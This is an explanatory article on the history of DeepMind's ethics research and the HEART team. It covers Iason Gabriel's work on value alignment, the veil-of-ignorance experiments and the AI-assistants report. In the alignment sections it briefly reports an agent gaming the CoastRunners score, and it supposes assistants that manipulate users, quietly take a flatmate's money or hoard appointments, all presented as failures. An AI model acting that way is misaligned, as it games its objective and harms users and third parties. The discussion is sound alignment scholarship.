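# Google DeepMind's HEART team: origins, formation and development

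## DeepMind Ethics & Society, the research unit launched in 2017

DeepMind, the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, launched DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017 to research the social effects of AI. Google DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART), a group of philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists, came years later. The political philosopher Iason Gabriel leads the team, according to his Japanese Wikipedia entry, *イアソン・ガブリエル* (2026). In a short MATS biography, *Matija Franklin*, the research scientist and HEART member describes work on the social effects of advanced AI, its alignment with human values, and the design of AI agents (systems that plan and take actions towards a goal).

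### DeepMind in 2017

In 2017, DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google had owned since 2014. The public knew it mainly for AlphaGo, a program that beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go, that year. DeepMind's researchers borrowed ideas from neuroscience to build systems that could plan, remember and learn. By the end of the year, according to DeepMind's annual review, *2017* (2017), Google Assistant was already using voices generated by a DeepMind model, and DeepMind had agreements with four trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) for Streams, a phone app for hospital clinicians.

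DeepMind already had an established technical safety team, so the new unit took on different questions. AI safety, as DeepMind used the term, is largely the engineering problem of building a system that reliably does what its makers want. DeepMind's *Safety and Ethics*, a later, undated page, divided the work into specification (stating correctly what the system should do), robustness (making sure it still does that in unexpected conditions) and assurance (checking and controlling it in use). Researchers in AI ethics start with the people a system affects. They ask whether anyone should build it, who gains and who loses from it, and who is responsible for the harm it does.

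In its coverage of the launch, Science Trends recalled an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that estimated how likely defendants in Broward County, Florida, were to reoffend. ProPublica found that the software overstated the risk for Black defendants compared with white ones. Such a program can be entirely reliable in the engineering sense, producing exactly the score its designers specified. Deleting race from the data does little to help, because the quality of local schools or housing can stand in for race. Reliability tests cannot settle whether a court should use the score at all, or which errors are worse.

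Technical safety and ethics overlap. DeepMind used the same phrase, "meaningful human control", for the aim of its technical safety team and for a founding premise of its ethics unit. An engineer who specifies what a system should do also has to take somebody's wishes as the standard. Deciding whose wishes and which values to use is part of the problem of value alignment, which Gabriel later took up.

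### The launch and the plan

Sean Legassick and Verity Harding, the unit's co-leads, announced DeepMind Ethics & Society on 3 October 2017. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) gave it a "dual aim": to help technologists put ethics into practice, and to help society foresee and steer the effects of AI so that everyone benefits. The announcement put one small team in charge of both, though they are rather different jobs. Helping technologists means working inside the laboratory alongside engineers with projects to finish, while helping society means publishing, funding outsiders and talking to governments and the public.

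Both co-leads came from policy work. Harding had advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister, then worked on policy for Google in Europe and for DeepMind. Legassick was a technology consultant who had become a policy adviser at DeepMind. The unit had been in preparation for 18 months, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). IBTimes UK reported that it opened with eight staff and six outside Fellows, and that DeepMind planned to reach about 25 staff within a year. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* also reported nine partnerships with other research institutions, a large number for a staff of eight, which suggests DeepMind expected outsiders to do much of the work.

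AI Business listed privacy, transparency, fairness, economic effects, governance and accountability among the unit's research themes, and Quartz mentioned algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) reported that DeepMind planned to conduct some of this research itself, pay for more of it elsewhere across the humanities and social sciences, and hold public discussions.

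Five principles governed the work. Research should serve the social and environmental good; it should be rigorous and evidence-based, transparent and open, diverse and interdisciplinary, and collaborative and inclusive. Most of this is too general to break. The exception is transparency, where Science Trends reported some definite commitments:

- The unit would be open about its partners and its projects.
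- Its grants would be unrestricted, and it would not try to influence the results of studies that it commissioned.
- Outside researchers who worked with the unit would disclose any money they had received from it.

The unit also promised to submit its research to peer review. These rules protected academics with DeepMind grants. They gave less protection to the unit's own staff, because DeepMind set their budget and could change their jobs. The rules also left DeepMind free to choose whom to fund.

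The Fellows were the other source of independence. DeepMind named five of them in its year-end review: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for work on the risks of machines far more intelligent than people; the climate change specialist Christiana Figueres; James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute; and the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs. Legassick and Harding wrote that the unit would benefit from the Fellows' "advice and guidance". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' blog post *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (2023), which dates from the launch despite now carrying a later date, quoted a stronger description, in which the Fellows would "help provide oversight".

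The Fellows' role seems too limited to call oversight. The launch announcement and the press coverage don't mention any power to vote on, inspect or stop DeepMind's projects. The Fellows could criticise the unit's research and suggest directions for it, and their reputations gave them some leverage if they chose to complain in public. Manyika later moved from this outside role to a job at Google. When Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merger with Google Brain, another Google laboratory, that gave the company its present name, its chief executive counted Manyika among the colleagues who had worked on coordinating Google's AI efforts.

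### What the unit produced

DeepMind expected to publish the unit's first papers in 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). No source consulted lists papers published under the unit's name or identifies the universities that received its grants.

The day after the launch, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced that it would run a lecture series with DeepMind in 2018 on AI research and its consequences for society. That autumn, DeepMind brought Joy Buolamwini, who leads the Algorithmic Justice League, and people from Human Rights Watch, the campaign group Article 36 and the British armed forces to a session at the Wired Live conference. They discussed biased algorithms and limits on lethal autonomous weapons. In *Safety and Ethics*, DeepMind reported that it had since supported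 the Royal Society and the RSA, another British learned society, in holding public discussions and citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate on a question. It also reported giving unrestricted grants to "several universities" but did not state the amounts.

DeepMind staff published on ethics in the years that followed. DeepMind (2022) listed papers from the previous two years on decolonial approaches to AI, fairness to queer people and the social risks of language models, but did not credit them to Ethics & Society. On this evidence, the unit was more active in convening and funding than in publishing, though a list of its papers could change that judgement.

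### Doubts at the launch

The unit opened three months after Britain's data privacy regulator found, in July 2017, that the Royal Free, a London NHS trust, had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records (Fortune, 2019). DeepMind and the trust had signed an agreement in 2015 to share patient data for Streams, which was meant to help doctors spot patients at risk of acute kidney injury. A *New Scientist* investigation in 2016 revealed how much data DeepMind could see. The regulator's finding was against the trust, but DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also apologised.

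Many critics objected to the timing of the launch, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017). The dates only partly support the suspicion that DeepMind created the unit in response to the controversy over its hospital project. If the unit took 18 months to prepare, work on it began around April 2016, more than a year before the regulator ruled. It could still have been a response to the first public criticism of the project, which also dates from 2016.

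DeepMind responded directly to the affair through separate oversight of its health business. In February 2016 it had appointed nine independent experts to review its NHS work, which led Quartz to withdraw a sentence questioning how those partnerships were reviewed. In its year-end review, DeepMind pointed to the panel's first annual report, workshops with patients and carers, and a planned tool for auditing data use. It also referred readers to an account of the lessons it had drawn from the regulator's findings.

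The launch of Ethics & Society also drew attention back to a separate AI ethics board, which Google and DeepMind had agreed to set up when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The board first met in early 2016, Silicon Republic reported, and neither its members nor its subjects were public. Natasha Lomas, a journalist at TechCrunch, argued that DeepMind should publish the members' names or at least explain why it would not. Suleyman told Wired UK, according to Quartz, that the board dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and that this was a problem 10 to 30 years away. His answer explained why the board had little to do with hospital records, but not why the names were secret.

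Lomas also doubted that a company could fund impartial research into the ethics of a technology from which it hoped to profit. DeepMind's rules on grants partly addressed this doubt, for the reasons given above. Quartz was sceptical of such initiatives in general, and complained that the Partnership on AI, an industry body that DeepMind had helped to found, had done little since May 2017 beyond reposting its board members on Twitter. At the end of the year DeepMind in effect replied, reporting that the Partnership had gained 43 members and an executive director, though these were signs of growth rather than results.

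The most important disagreement was over whether the unit would examine DeepMind itself. Quartz saw "no indication" that it would. SiliconANGLE reported that the unit would draw up ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work, and suggested that an in-house team might keep the company from misusing its technology. Legassick and Harding's announcement is consistent with either reading, since putting ethics into practice could mean reviewing colleagues' projects or only writing papers for them to consult.

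### From one unit to several teams

No source consulted explains why or exactly when DeepMind reorganised Ethics & Society, or when Legassick left it. The outline of these events has to be inferred from biographies and job adverts, many of them undated.

Suleyman, who had defended the unit in the press, was the first prominent figure to leave. In late 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health, and Suleyman lost the day-to-day running of DeepMind's health work. Fortune reported that he was on leave by August 2019. That December, DeepMind (2019) announced his move to a new role at Google. Nothing in these accounts connects his departure with Ethics & Society.

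Harding stayed longer. The undated notes to a podcast episode, DeepMind's *AI for everyone*, still give her title as co-lead of Ethics & Society. They recommend an exhibition that was to run until October 2020, so they must have been written before then. Her title later changed. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding* records that she went there on secondment from DeepMind, where she had set up and run a team called Policy and Partnerships. According to the college, the team's purpose was to study what AI does in the world and to help make it benefit everyone. This wording is very close to DeepMind's 2017 description of Ethics & Society, so Policy and Partnerships may have been the old unit, or a large part of it, under another name, although the college does not make the connection. A profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Jennifer Bernal*, introduces Bernal as the team's acting head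 and describes her work with governments. A later biography, Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*, credits Harding with co-founding DeepMind's "policy, ethics and socio-technical teams".

DeepMind kept the name Ethics & Society for a team with a narrower role. An undated job advert, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, described a team that worked with researchers across DeepMind to consider the consequences of their projects. The bioethicist would weigh the benefits and risks of life-sciences research, consult outside experts and make recommendations, "primarily to guide our teams". The listed duties did not include publishing research. Quartz had expected the original unit to focus on matters other than DeepMind's own work, which was this team's main concern.

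Such a review changed how DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) described an Institutional Review Committee of ethicists, safety experts, engineers and policy staff that met every two weeks. As AlphaFold's promise became clear in 2020, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, human rights and other fields. They persuaded it to keep low-confidence predictions, which it had considered leaving out, and to label the confidence of each prediction clearly. The committee then endorsed a free public release. This is DeepMind's own account of a success, so it is poor evidence of how the committee treated a project that someone badly wanted to release. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not mention the Ethics & Society team, and its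 part in the review, if any, is unknown.

By then DeepMind had a separate team for academic research, the Ethics Research Team. It advertised an internship there, starting in May 2022, for a specialist in the philosophy of mind or cognitive science who would write papers and briefings on ethics, society and AI. In another advert, *Ethics Research Scientist*, DeepMind asked for a record of publication in leading journals and listed "AI safety and value alignment" as one suitable research background. That subject was closer to the technical safety team's concerns than most of what the 2017 unit had announced. Gabriel worked in the Ethics Research Team before HEART had its name.

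## Iason Gabriel's move from political philosophy to value alignment

Iason Gabriel came to AI from political philosophy and aid work. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* introduces him as HEART's leader. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he earned a doctorate in political theory at Oxford and was a fellow in politics at St John's College, Oxford. He also worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan. MINT's *Iason Gabriel*, a research group's web biography, adds visiting posts at Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the World Bank. Neither biography gives dates for these jobs.

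### Effective altruism and the trouble with maximising

Several of Gabriel's later ideas about AI already appear in his 2017 paper on charity, *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can, typically by giving to the charities with the best evidence of results. Gabriel distinguished a thin version, in which people should use their spare resources to do the most good, from a thick version, which measures good by welfare and aims for the largest total. He argued that the thick version gives no independent weight to equality, the urgent claims of the worst-off, or rights.

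One of his cases, Ultra-poverty, has a donor choose between two programmes. One helps literate men in cities and lifts many of them out of poverty. The other helps illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who need help more, but raises total welfare by less. A donor who maximises welfare chooses the first programme every time, so the poorest people are repeatedly passed over.

Gabriel still thought the movement deserved support. He suggested that it check its recommendations for serious harms to individuals, tailor its advice to donors with different values, and look for priorities that hold up under several moral theories. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, replied that he had described the movement too narrowly, as roughly utilitarianism applied to global poverty and health. Gabriel had limited his criticism to the thick version and acknowledged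 that not every member held all of its beliefs, so the disagreement was partly about how many did, which does not affect his objection to maximising.

### Arrival at DeepMind and the Ethics Research Team

The evidence for when Gabriel joined DeepMind is weak. me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*, an unsigned profile that seems to draw on other web pages, gives August 2017, two months before DeepMind launched Ethics & Society. It also dates his promotion from senior to staff research scientist to October 2020. That promotion date is consistent with better sources. The Future of Life Institute listed him as a senior research scientist in September 2020, and the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Iason Gabriel* listed him as a staff research scientist in March 2022. This makes the profile more credible, but nothing confirms the month he joined.

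Gabriel was writing about AI by March 2018, when the economist Brad DeLong posted an extract from Gabriel's essay "The case for fairer algorithms" (DeLong 2018, *Should-Read*). In it, Gabriel discussed job-search tools that showed men better-paid jobs and image recognition that worked less well for minorities. He held technologists responsible for such bias and rejected the idea that technology is neutral. His subject was general AI ethics, close to the themes that DeepMind had announced for its new unit.

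It is unclear whether Gabriel formally belonged to that unit. An undated Goldsmiths page, *DeepMind experts visit our AI, Disruptive Technologies and the Law*, placed him in the "AI Ethics and Society Team" but also called it the "Ethics Team". The visit involved a discussion of two papers from 2020, the year the podcast placed him in the Ethics Research Team, so the university may have been using an old or informal name. His 2020 paper on alignment thanks the unit's co-lead, Sean Legassick, and three of its outside Fellows: Nick Bostrom, James Manyika and Diane Coyle. He may well have been a member, but a colleague from another team could also have thanked them.

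In its advert for the Ethics Research Team, *Ethics Research Scientist*, DeepMind sought people with doctorates in fields such as moral or political philosophy, critical theory, science and technology studies, or human-computer interaction, and some familiarity with AI. Recruits would publish peer-reviewed research and study how people interact with AI systems, with particular attention to vulnerable, marginalised or otherwise disadvantaged groups. They would also help design ethics training for other DeepMind teams, write case studies mainly for internal use, and support the company's review processes, though the advert does not mention any power to block a project.

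The advert is undated, but it names the employer as DeepMind, which suggests that it predates the 2023 merger that created Google DeepMind. The team existed by September 2020, so the advert probably dates from between roughly 2020 and early 2023, though it could be older. Gabriel did some comparable work outside the company when he helped to create the ethics review process at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*.

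### Why engineers cannot leave the values until later

Gabriel turned to value alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). DeepMind published his summary of the paper that January, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published the full version in October. He told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to show machine-learning researchers that the choice of values deserved attention, and to show philosophers that AI was worth studying.

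The paper divides alignment into a technical question, how to build systems that reliably act on given values, and a normative question, which values those should be. Gabriel doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people choose later, a view he called the "simple thesis". He thought the method of building a system might affect which values it could hold.

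His main example was reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward over time. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, has the same form. If the reward stands for happiness, the agent and the utilitarian both maximise the same kind of quantity.

Other moral theories fit optimisation less easily. A right rules out certain acts even when they would do more good in total, while an optimiser is built to make any trade-off that raises its score. Engineers can add constraints, but Gabriel noted that they have to specify these fully in advance, and that the agent then respects them only approximately. Kantian ethics is harder still to implement, since the agent would have to understand what a reason is and test whether everyone could act on a given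 reason.

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Gabriel for the podcast, objected that calculating the happiness that follows from every act is impossibly difficult, so an agent trained to maximise happiness might learn to respect rights and cultivate virtues as useful shortcuts, as human utilitarians often do. Gabriel called this "a very interesting conjecture" and allowed that it might be plausible from an evolutionary point of view. He replied that some parts of morality, such as human dignity, do not seem to rest on happiness, and he doubted that an agent starting from happiness would arrive at rights. An agent that respects rights only as a shortcut also has reason to ignore them when respecting them no longer increases happiness, which is when rights are supposed to hold. Neither side had much evidence, and Gabriel admitted that his own view was largely conjecture because nobody had really tried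 to build a full utilitarian or Kantian agent.

Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing values by having agents learn them from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the agent observes a person's behaviour and infers what reward the person is pursuing. Gabriel argued that somebody still has to decide whose behaviour counts, including whether to use data from people who act cruelly and, if the agent is to learn from a moral expert, who that expert is. Facts about what people do cannot settle what they ought to do, since whole societies have been wrong about morality.

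### Six things an AI system could align with

People who call for "aligned" AI may mean quite different things by it. Gabriel separated six possible targets, and a single case shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a woman who gambles heavily tells an AI assistant with access to her accounts to get her the rent money by Friday. (The case is an illustration, not one of Gabriel's.)

| Target | What the assistant acts on | What it might do |
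|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her literal words | Sell the car she needs for work |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | Keep the car, but play online poker if that is how she means to raise the money |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Place bets, because she usually bets whatever money she has |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and well informed | Probably avoid betting, though she might know the odds and still want the thrill |
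| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Keep her housed, even by quietly taking a flatmate's money |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Leave the flatmate's money alone and ask the landlord for more time |

AI systems that followed instructions too literally were already a practical problem in 2020. Gabriel cited an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. Following people's intentions would avoid that mistake, but those intentions can be foolish or harmful.

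Revealed preferences give a system plenty of data, but the data are ambiguous. Many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and everyday choices are a poor guide to what someone would want in a rare emergency. Gabriel worried more that people who have lived with deprivation often learn to want less, a point he took from the economist Amartya Sen. A system that served their existing preferences would treat the effects of injustice as if they were free choices.

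Giving people better information does not fully solve this, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Looking after people's interests protects them better from self-harm, and Gabriel treated it as a rough limit on acceptable AI. But it does not settle what to do when interests conflict, or whether future generations and animals count.

He therefore favoured aligning AI systems with values, in the form of principles that leave people free to direct a system within moral limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless they harm others, has this structure. Gabriel did not think that designers must first settle whether moral facts exist. In practice they can only align a system with people's beliefs about value, and shared beliefs help communities to cooperate whether or not they are objectively true. This approach is workable, but it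 leaves open whose beliefs to use.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel thought that building AI to follow the correct moral theory would fail, even if somebody found that theory. His argument rests on what the American philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that free people who reason well will still disagree about how to live. Someone who knew the moral truth could not count on persuading everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel saw the task as finding principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, and he considered three ways of doing so.

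The first looks for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate, since thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended them. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harm, and give an AI system little guidance on what to do instead. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also looked at AI ethics codes, using a 2019 survey of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness. The survey also found that the documents interpreted the principles differently, that companies had written the largest share, and that Africa and South America were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that talk of a global consensus might be premature.

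Another approach is to imagine people choosing principles behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance". They don't know what their position in society or their moral beliefs will be, so they can't choose rules that favour themselves. Gabriel expected people in this situation to want AI that was safe and open to human control. More tentatively, he thought they might insist that it benefit the worst-off.

The remaining approach combines people's actual views. Adding up preferences runs into a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet identified in the 18th century. Suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority rule produces no winner. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of mild conditions. Gabriel preferred voting together with public debate. This cannot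 escape these paradoxes either, but it can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them.

One objection is that a fair procedure is not morally neutral. Gabriel's three approaches start from the belief that people are free and equal, which some people reject. The Future of Life Institute similarly noted in its introduction to the interview that any procedure for choosing values brings its own moral assumptions. When Perry asked what assumptions he would start from, Gabriel said that designers could begin with ideas that already had wide support, such as the value of human life and fair treatment, and defend them with reasons. This is a sensible start, but it does not remove the objection. His approach requires people to accept less than a complete moral theory would, and its appeal depends on that difference being large.

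Gabriel then extended the argument from individuals to institutions. He and the political theorist Vafa Ghazavi observed that most technical work focused on one person directing one agent, and called for more thought about alignment with society as a whole (Gabriel and Ghazavi, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, 2021). In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he applied Rawls's theory of justice to AI systems that shape a society's main institutions. He argued that such systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

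### Testing the veil of ignorance

By 2023 Gabriel and his colleagues had turned one of the three approaches into an experiment. Three of the company's researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that developers were building values into AI without saying so, and that they wanted people to choose those values fairly. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people online and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

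Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three players were bots, although in four of the five studies participants believed they were people. Some fields had many trees and others few. Each participant had to choose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with rich fields, or it could help the players who were worst off. The donor in Ultra-poverty faces nearly the same choice. Participants in the control group knew which field they had when they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterwards.

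The odds ratio in the table compares the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off with the odds in the control group. A ratio of 1 would mean the veil made no difference. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Version | Recruited | Analysed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic game, described in text and charts | 239 | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
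| 3 | Real-time game with an avatar | 891 | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels for the principles | 235 | 196 | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

The larger studies give a better estimate of the size of the effect, which they put well below the first result. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" but kept the charts showing who would get what. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that people need moral language to reason well about such choices. Another possibility is that the phrase "most disadvantaged" hinted to participants which answer was socially acceptable. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but Gabriel and McKee (2023) overstated the results in *How can we build human values into AI?*, DeepMind's public summary, by reporting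 that the pattern held consistently across all five versions.

The researchers also tested whether people would keep to their choices. After the game, they gave each participant a new field and asked them to choose a principle again. Some participants could gain by switching, and in the first three studies those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their original principle. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now do better under the other principle, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, against 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the veil group was no more likely to keep that choice (29%, against 33% of the control group). Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference between the two groups in how likely people were to keep their choices.

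Weidinger and colleagues attributed the results to concern for fairness. In study 1, by the researchers' measure, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political orientation for less. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had reached in another way. In study 5, the veil made people more likely to mention fairness but didn't significantly change what they chose, which casts some doubt on the idea that concern for fairness leads to the choice.

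The experiments give fairly good evidence that not knowing their own stakes makes people more willing to have an AI system help the worst-off, at least when the options are described in words. They do not show that prioritising the worst-off is right, and Weidinger and colleagues agreed that data alone cannot settle a moral question. Participants had only two options. They could not choose a compromise such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total harvest, which people had favoured in some earlier experiments. All the participants also lived in the United Kingdom, a narrow sample for a technology used around the world.

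The veil in the game also hid much less than the one in Gabriel's 2020 paper. Participants did not know which field they would get, but they still knew their own moral and political beliefs. The experiment therefore tested a remedy for self-interest, while reasonable pluralism concerns people who disagree even when they have nothing to gain. Participants' politics were only weakly linked to their choices, which is encouraging, but a choice about sharing out trees is unlikely to provoke the deepest moral disagreements. The participants also could not give any principle the legitimacy that Gabriel had associated with democratic endorsement, since nobody had elected them to choose for anyone else.

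## How the research turned to language models, assistants and agents

While Gabriel was working out which values AI should follow, he and other DeepMind researchers were studying language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas. Its 23 authors included Gabriel and Sean Legassick, who had co-led Ethics & Society and was evidently still at DeepMind.

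### The risks of language models

| Area | An example | Main origin of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model treats a family as always having a father, a mother and a child | Training text that contains harmful language and overrepresents some groups |
| Information hazards | A model reveals or correctly guesses private facts about someone | Private data in the training text, and the model's ability to draw inferences |
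| Misinformation harms | A user acts on bad medical or legal advice | Statistical methods that distinguish poorly between true and false statements |
| Malicious uses | A criminal produces personalised scams on a large scale | People who set out to cause harm |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A user overestimates a human-like chatbot and relies on it unsafely | Training objectives and product design |
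| Automation, access and environmental harms | Automation makes some jobs worse | Wide use of models whose benefits and risks fall unevenly |

The researchers collected these risks from work in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, and from civil society organisations and news reports. They added others from their own experience and labelled each risk as observed or anticipated. They traced the risks to their origins because an origin often suggests a remedy. If a model leaks private data from its training text, for example, engineers can remove such data from the text. But a remedy for one problem can make another worse, as when measures against toxic language make a model work less well for some social groups.

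This was a sensible way to find risks, but such a list does little to help engineers decide which to tackle first. It also came almost entirely from researchers. Weidinger and colleagues thought affected communities should take part, but left most of that for later work.

They began in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They did not weigh the benefits of language models, examine the working conditions of the people who label training data, or consider risks that depended on abilities several years away. Gabriel's next large project was mostly about such abilities.

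### What would come after language models

Gabriel described the project's origins to the mathematician Hannah Fry in an interview for DeepMind's podcast. Google later adapted the interview as Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025). He said that the work took almost two years and began with the question of what would come after language models. The researchers gradually realised that developers would build agents on top of these models, and began to ask what would happen to a society with a million or a billion agents. They hoped to work backwards from the likely consequences to better decisions in the present.

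If Gabriel was counting back from publication in April 2024, the work began around the middle of 2022, months before ChatGPT made language models famous. That would have been early, although he was speaking later, when many companies were already promoting agents.

The organisers asked economists, sociologists, computer scientists and others to apply their expertise to this imagined future. Privacy researchers, for instance, considered what privacy would mean when agents dealt with one another on people's behalf. The resulting report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), was a collaboration across Google and several universities. It had 57 authors and, according to TIME's *Iason Gabriel* (2024), 274 pages. Gabriel led it with Arianna Manzini, also at Google DeepMind, and Geoff Keeling, a philosopher then at Google Research. James Manyika, once an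 outside Fellow of Ethics & Society, was also a co-author.

It defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. An assistant asked to book a restaurant might find out what food the user likes, check their calendar, search the web, suggest a few places and fill in the booking form. The assistant decides how to reach the user's goal but should not set goals of its own.

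Two choices in this definition matter for the ethics. It depends on what developers intend a system to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. It also does not require an assistant to be morally good, so an assistant could do its job and still be bad for people.

Gabriel and colleagues called their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They combined evidence about existing technology and its users with informed guesses about what was coming, because they thought waiting for certainty would make it too late to intervene. They acknowledged that a report written mainly by experts would have blind spots, and encouraged others to test its conjectures through experiments and to involve the public directly.

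### Loyalty to the user and its limits

Gabriel and Keeling wrote the report's chapter on value alignment. Gabriel's 2020 paper was mainly about what an AI system should align with. In the chapter, they put more weight on whose claims the system should answer to, and described alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society, including people who never use the assistant.

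On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours:

- itself over the user or society, for example by manipulating the user to serve its own goals
- the user over society
- the developer over the user or society
- society over the user, for example by unduly restricting freedom in the name of national security

It is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, as when it simply breaks.

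Suppose a woman with a mild rash asks her assistant for the earliest possible appointment with a skin specialist. The assistant checks the clinic's website every few seconds, takes three cancelled appointments as they appear and holds them all until she chooses one. A man with a suspicious mole, who has no assistant, phones the clinic and finds nothing free. The assistant has wronged him by favouring its user at other people's expense, even though it told no lies and did what the woman wanted. The example is invented, but the chapter discusses this kind of conflict in general terms.

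Gabriel and Keeling wrote that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". They did not require strict impartiality, since people presumably want an assistant that takes their side. Checking for cancellations is probably acceptable by this standard, but holding three appointments to use one probably isn't. The cases in between depend on what "disproportionately" means, and Gabriel and Keeling thought that its meaning had to come from principles that a society endorses after fair deliberation. These principles might differ from place to place. For example, a health service could limit each patient to one held appointment or reserve cancellations for urgent cases.

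The problem grows as more people use assistants. If every patient's assistant holds spare appointments, patients as a group wait longer, but anyone whose assistant stops doing so waits even longer. Fry similarly suggested to Gabriel that people would want to buy whichever assistant gave them an advantage. Gabriel replied that assistants could work for their users within a coordinated system. That would help at the clinic, but somebody would have to run the system and persuade competing companies to join.

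This account gives the developer's commercial interests less protection. Gabriel and Keeling, both researchers at Google, reasoned that an assistant might be aligned but commercially unviable, for example if strong privacy settings pleased users but deprived the company of valuable data. TIME reported that the work would influence Google's AI systems and its rules for them, but no source consulted links a particular product decision to the report.

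### Fair treatment and human relationships

The chapter also assessed an influential standard for chatbots. Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling agreed that the standard had worked well in practice. But it gives little guidance when helping one person harms another, as at the clinic, or when a user's own interests conflict.

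Gabriel and Keeling took this criticism further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), published in *Philosophical Studies*. They argued that neither this standard nor alignment with human intentions tells an AI system enough about what to do when several parties are involved, and that both approaches rest on the wrong kind of justification. The man at the clinic could reasonably ask why he should accept the outcome, and saying that the assistant carried out the woman's intentions would not answer him. Gabriel and Keeling proposed to understand alignment as the fair treatment of claims, so that people on both sides can accept the principles behind a system's behaviour.

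This explains what has gone wrong at the clinic better than helpfulness does. It also makes alignment depend on finding a fair process. The 2024 chapter suggested several, including public deliberation and choices made behind a veil of ignorance, but did not explain what to do if they produced different principles.

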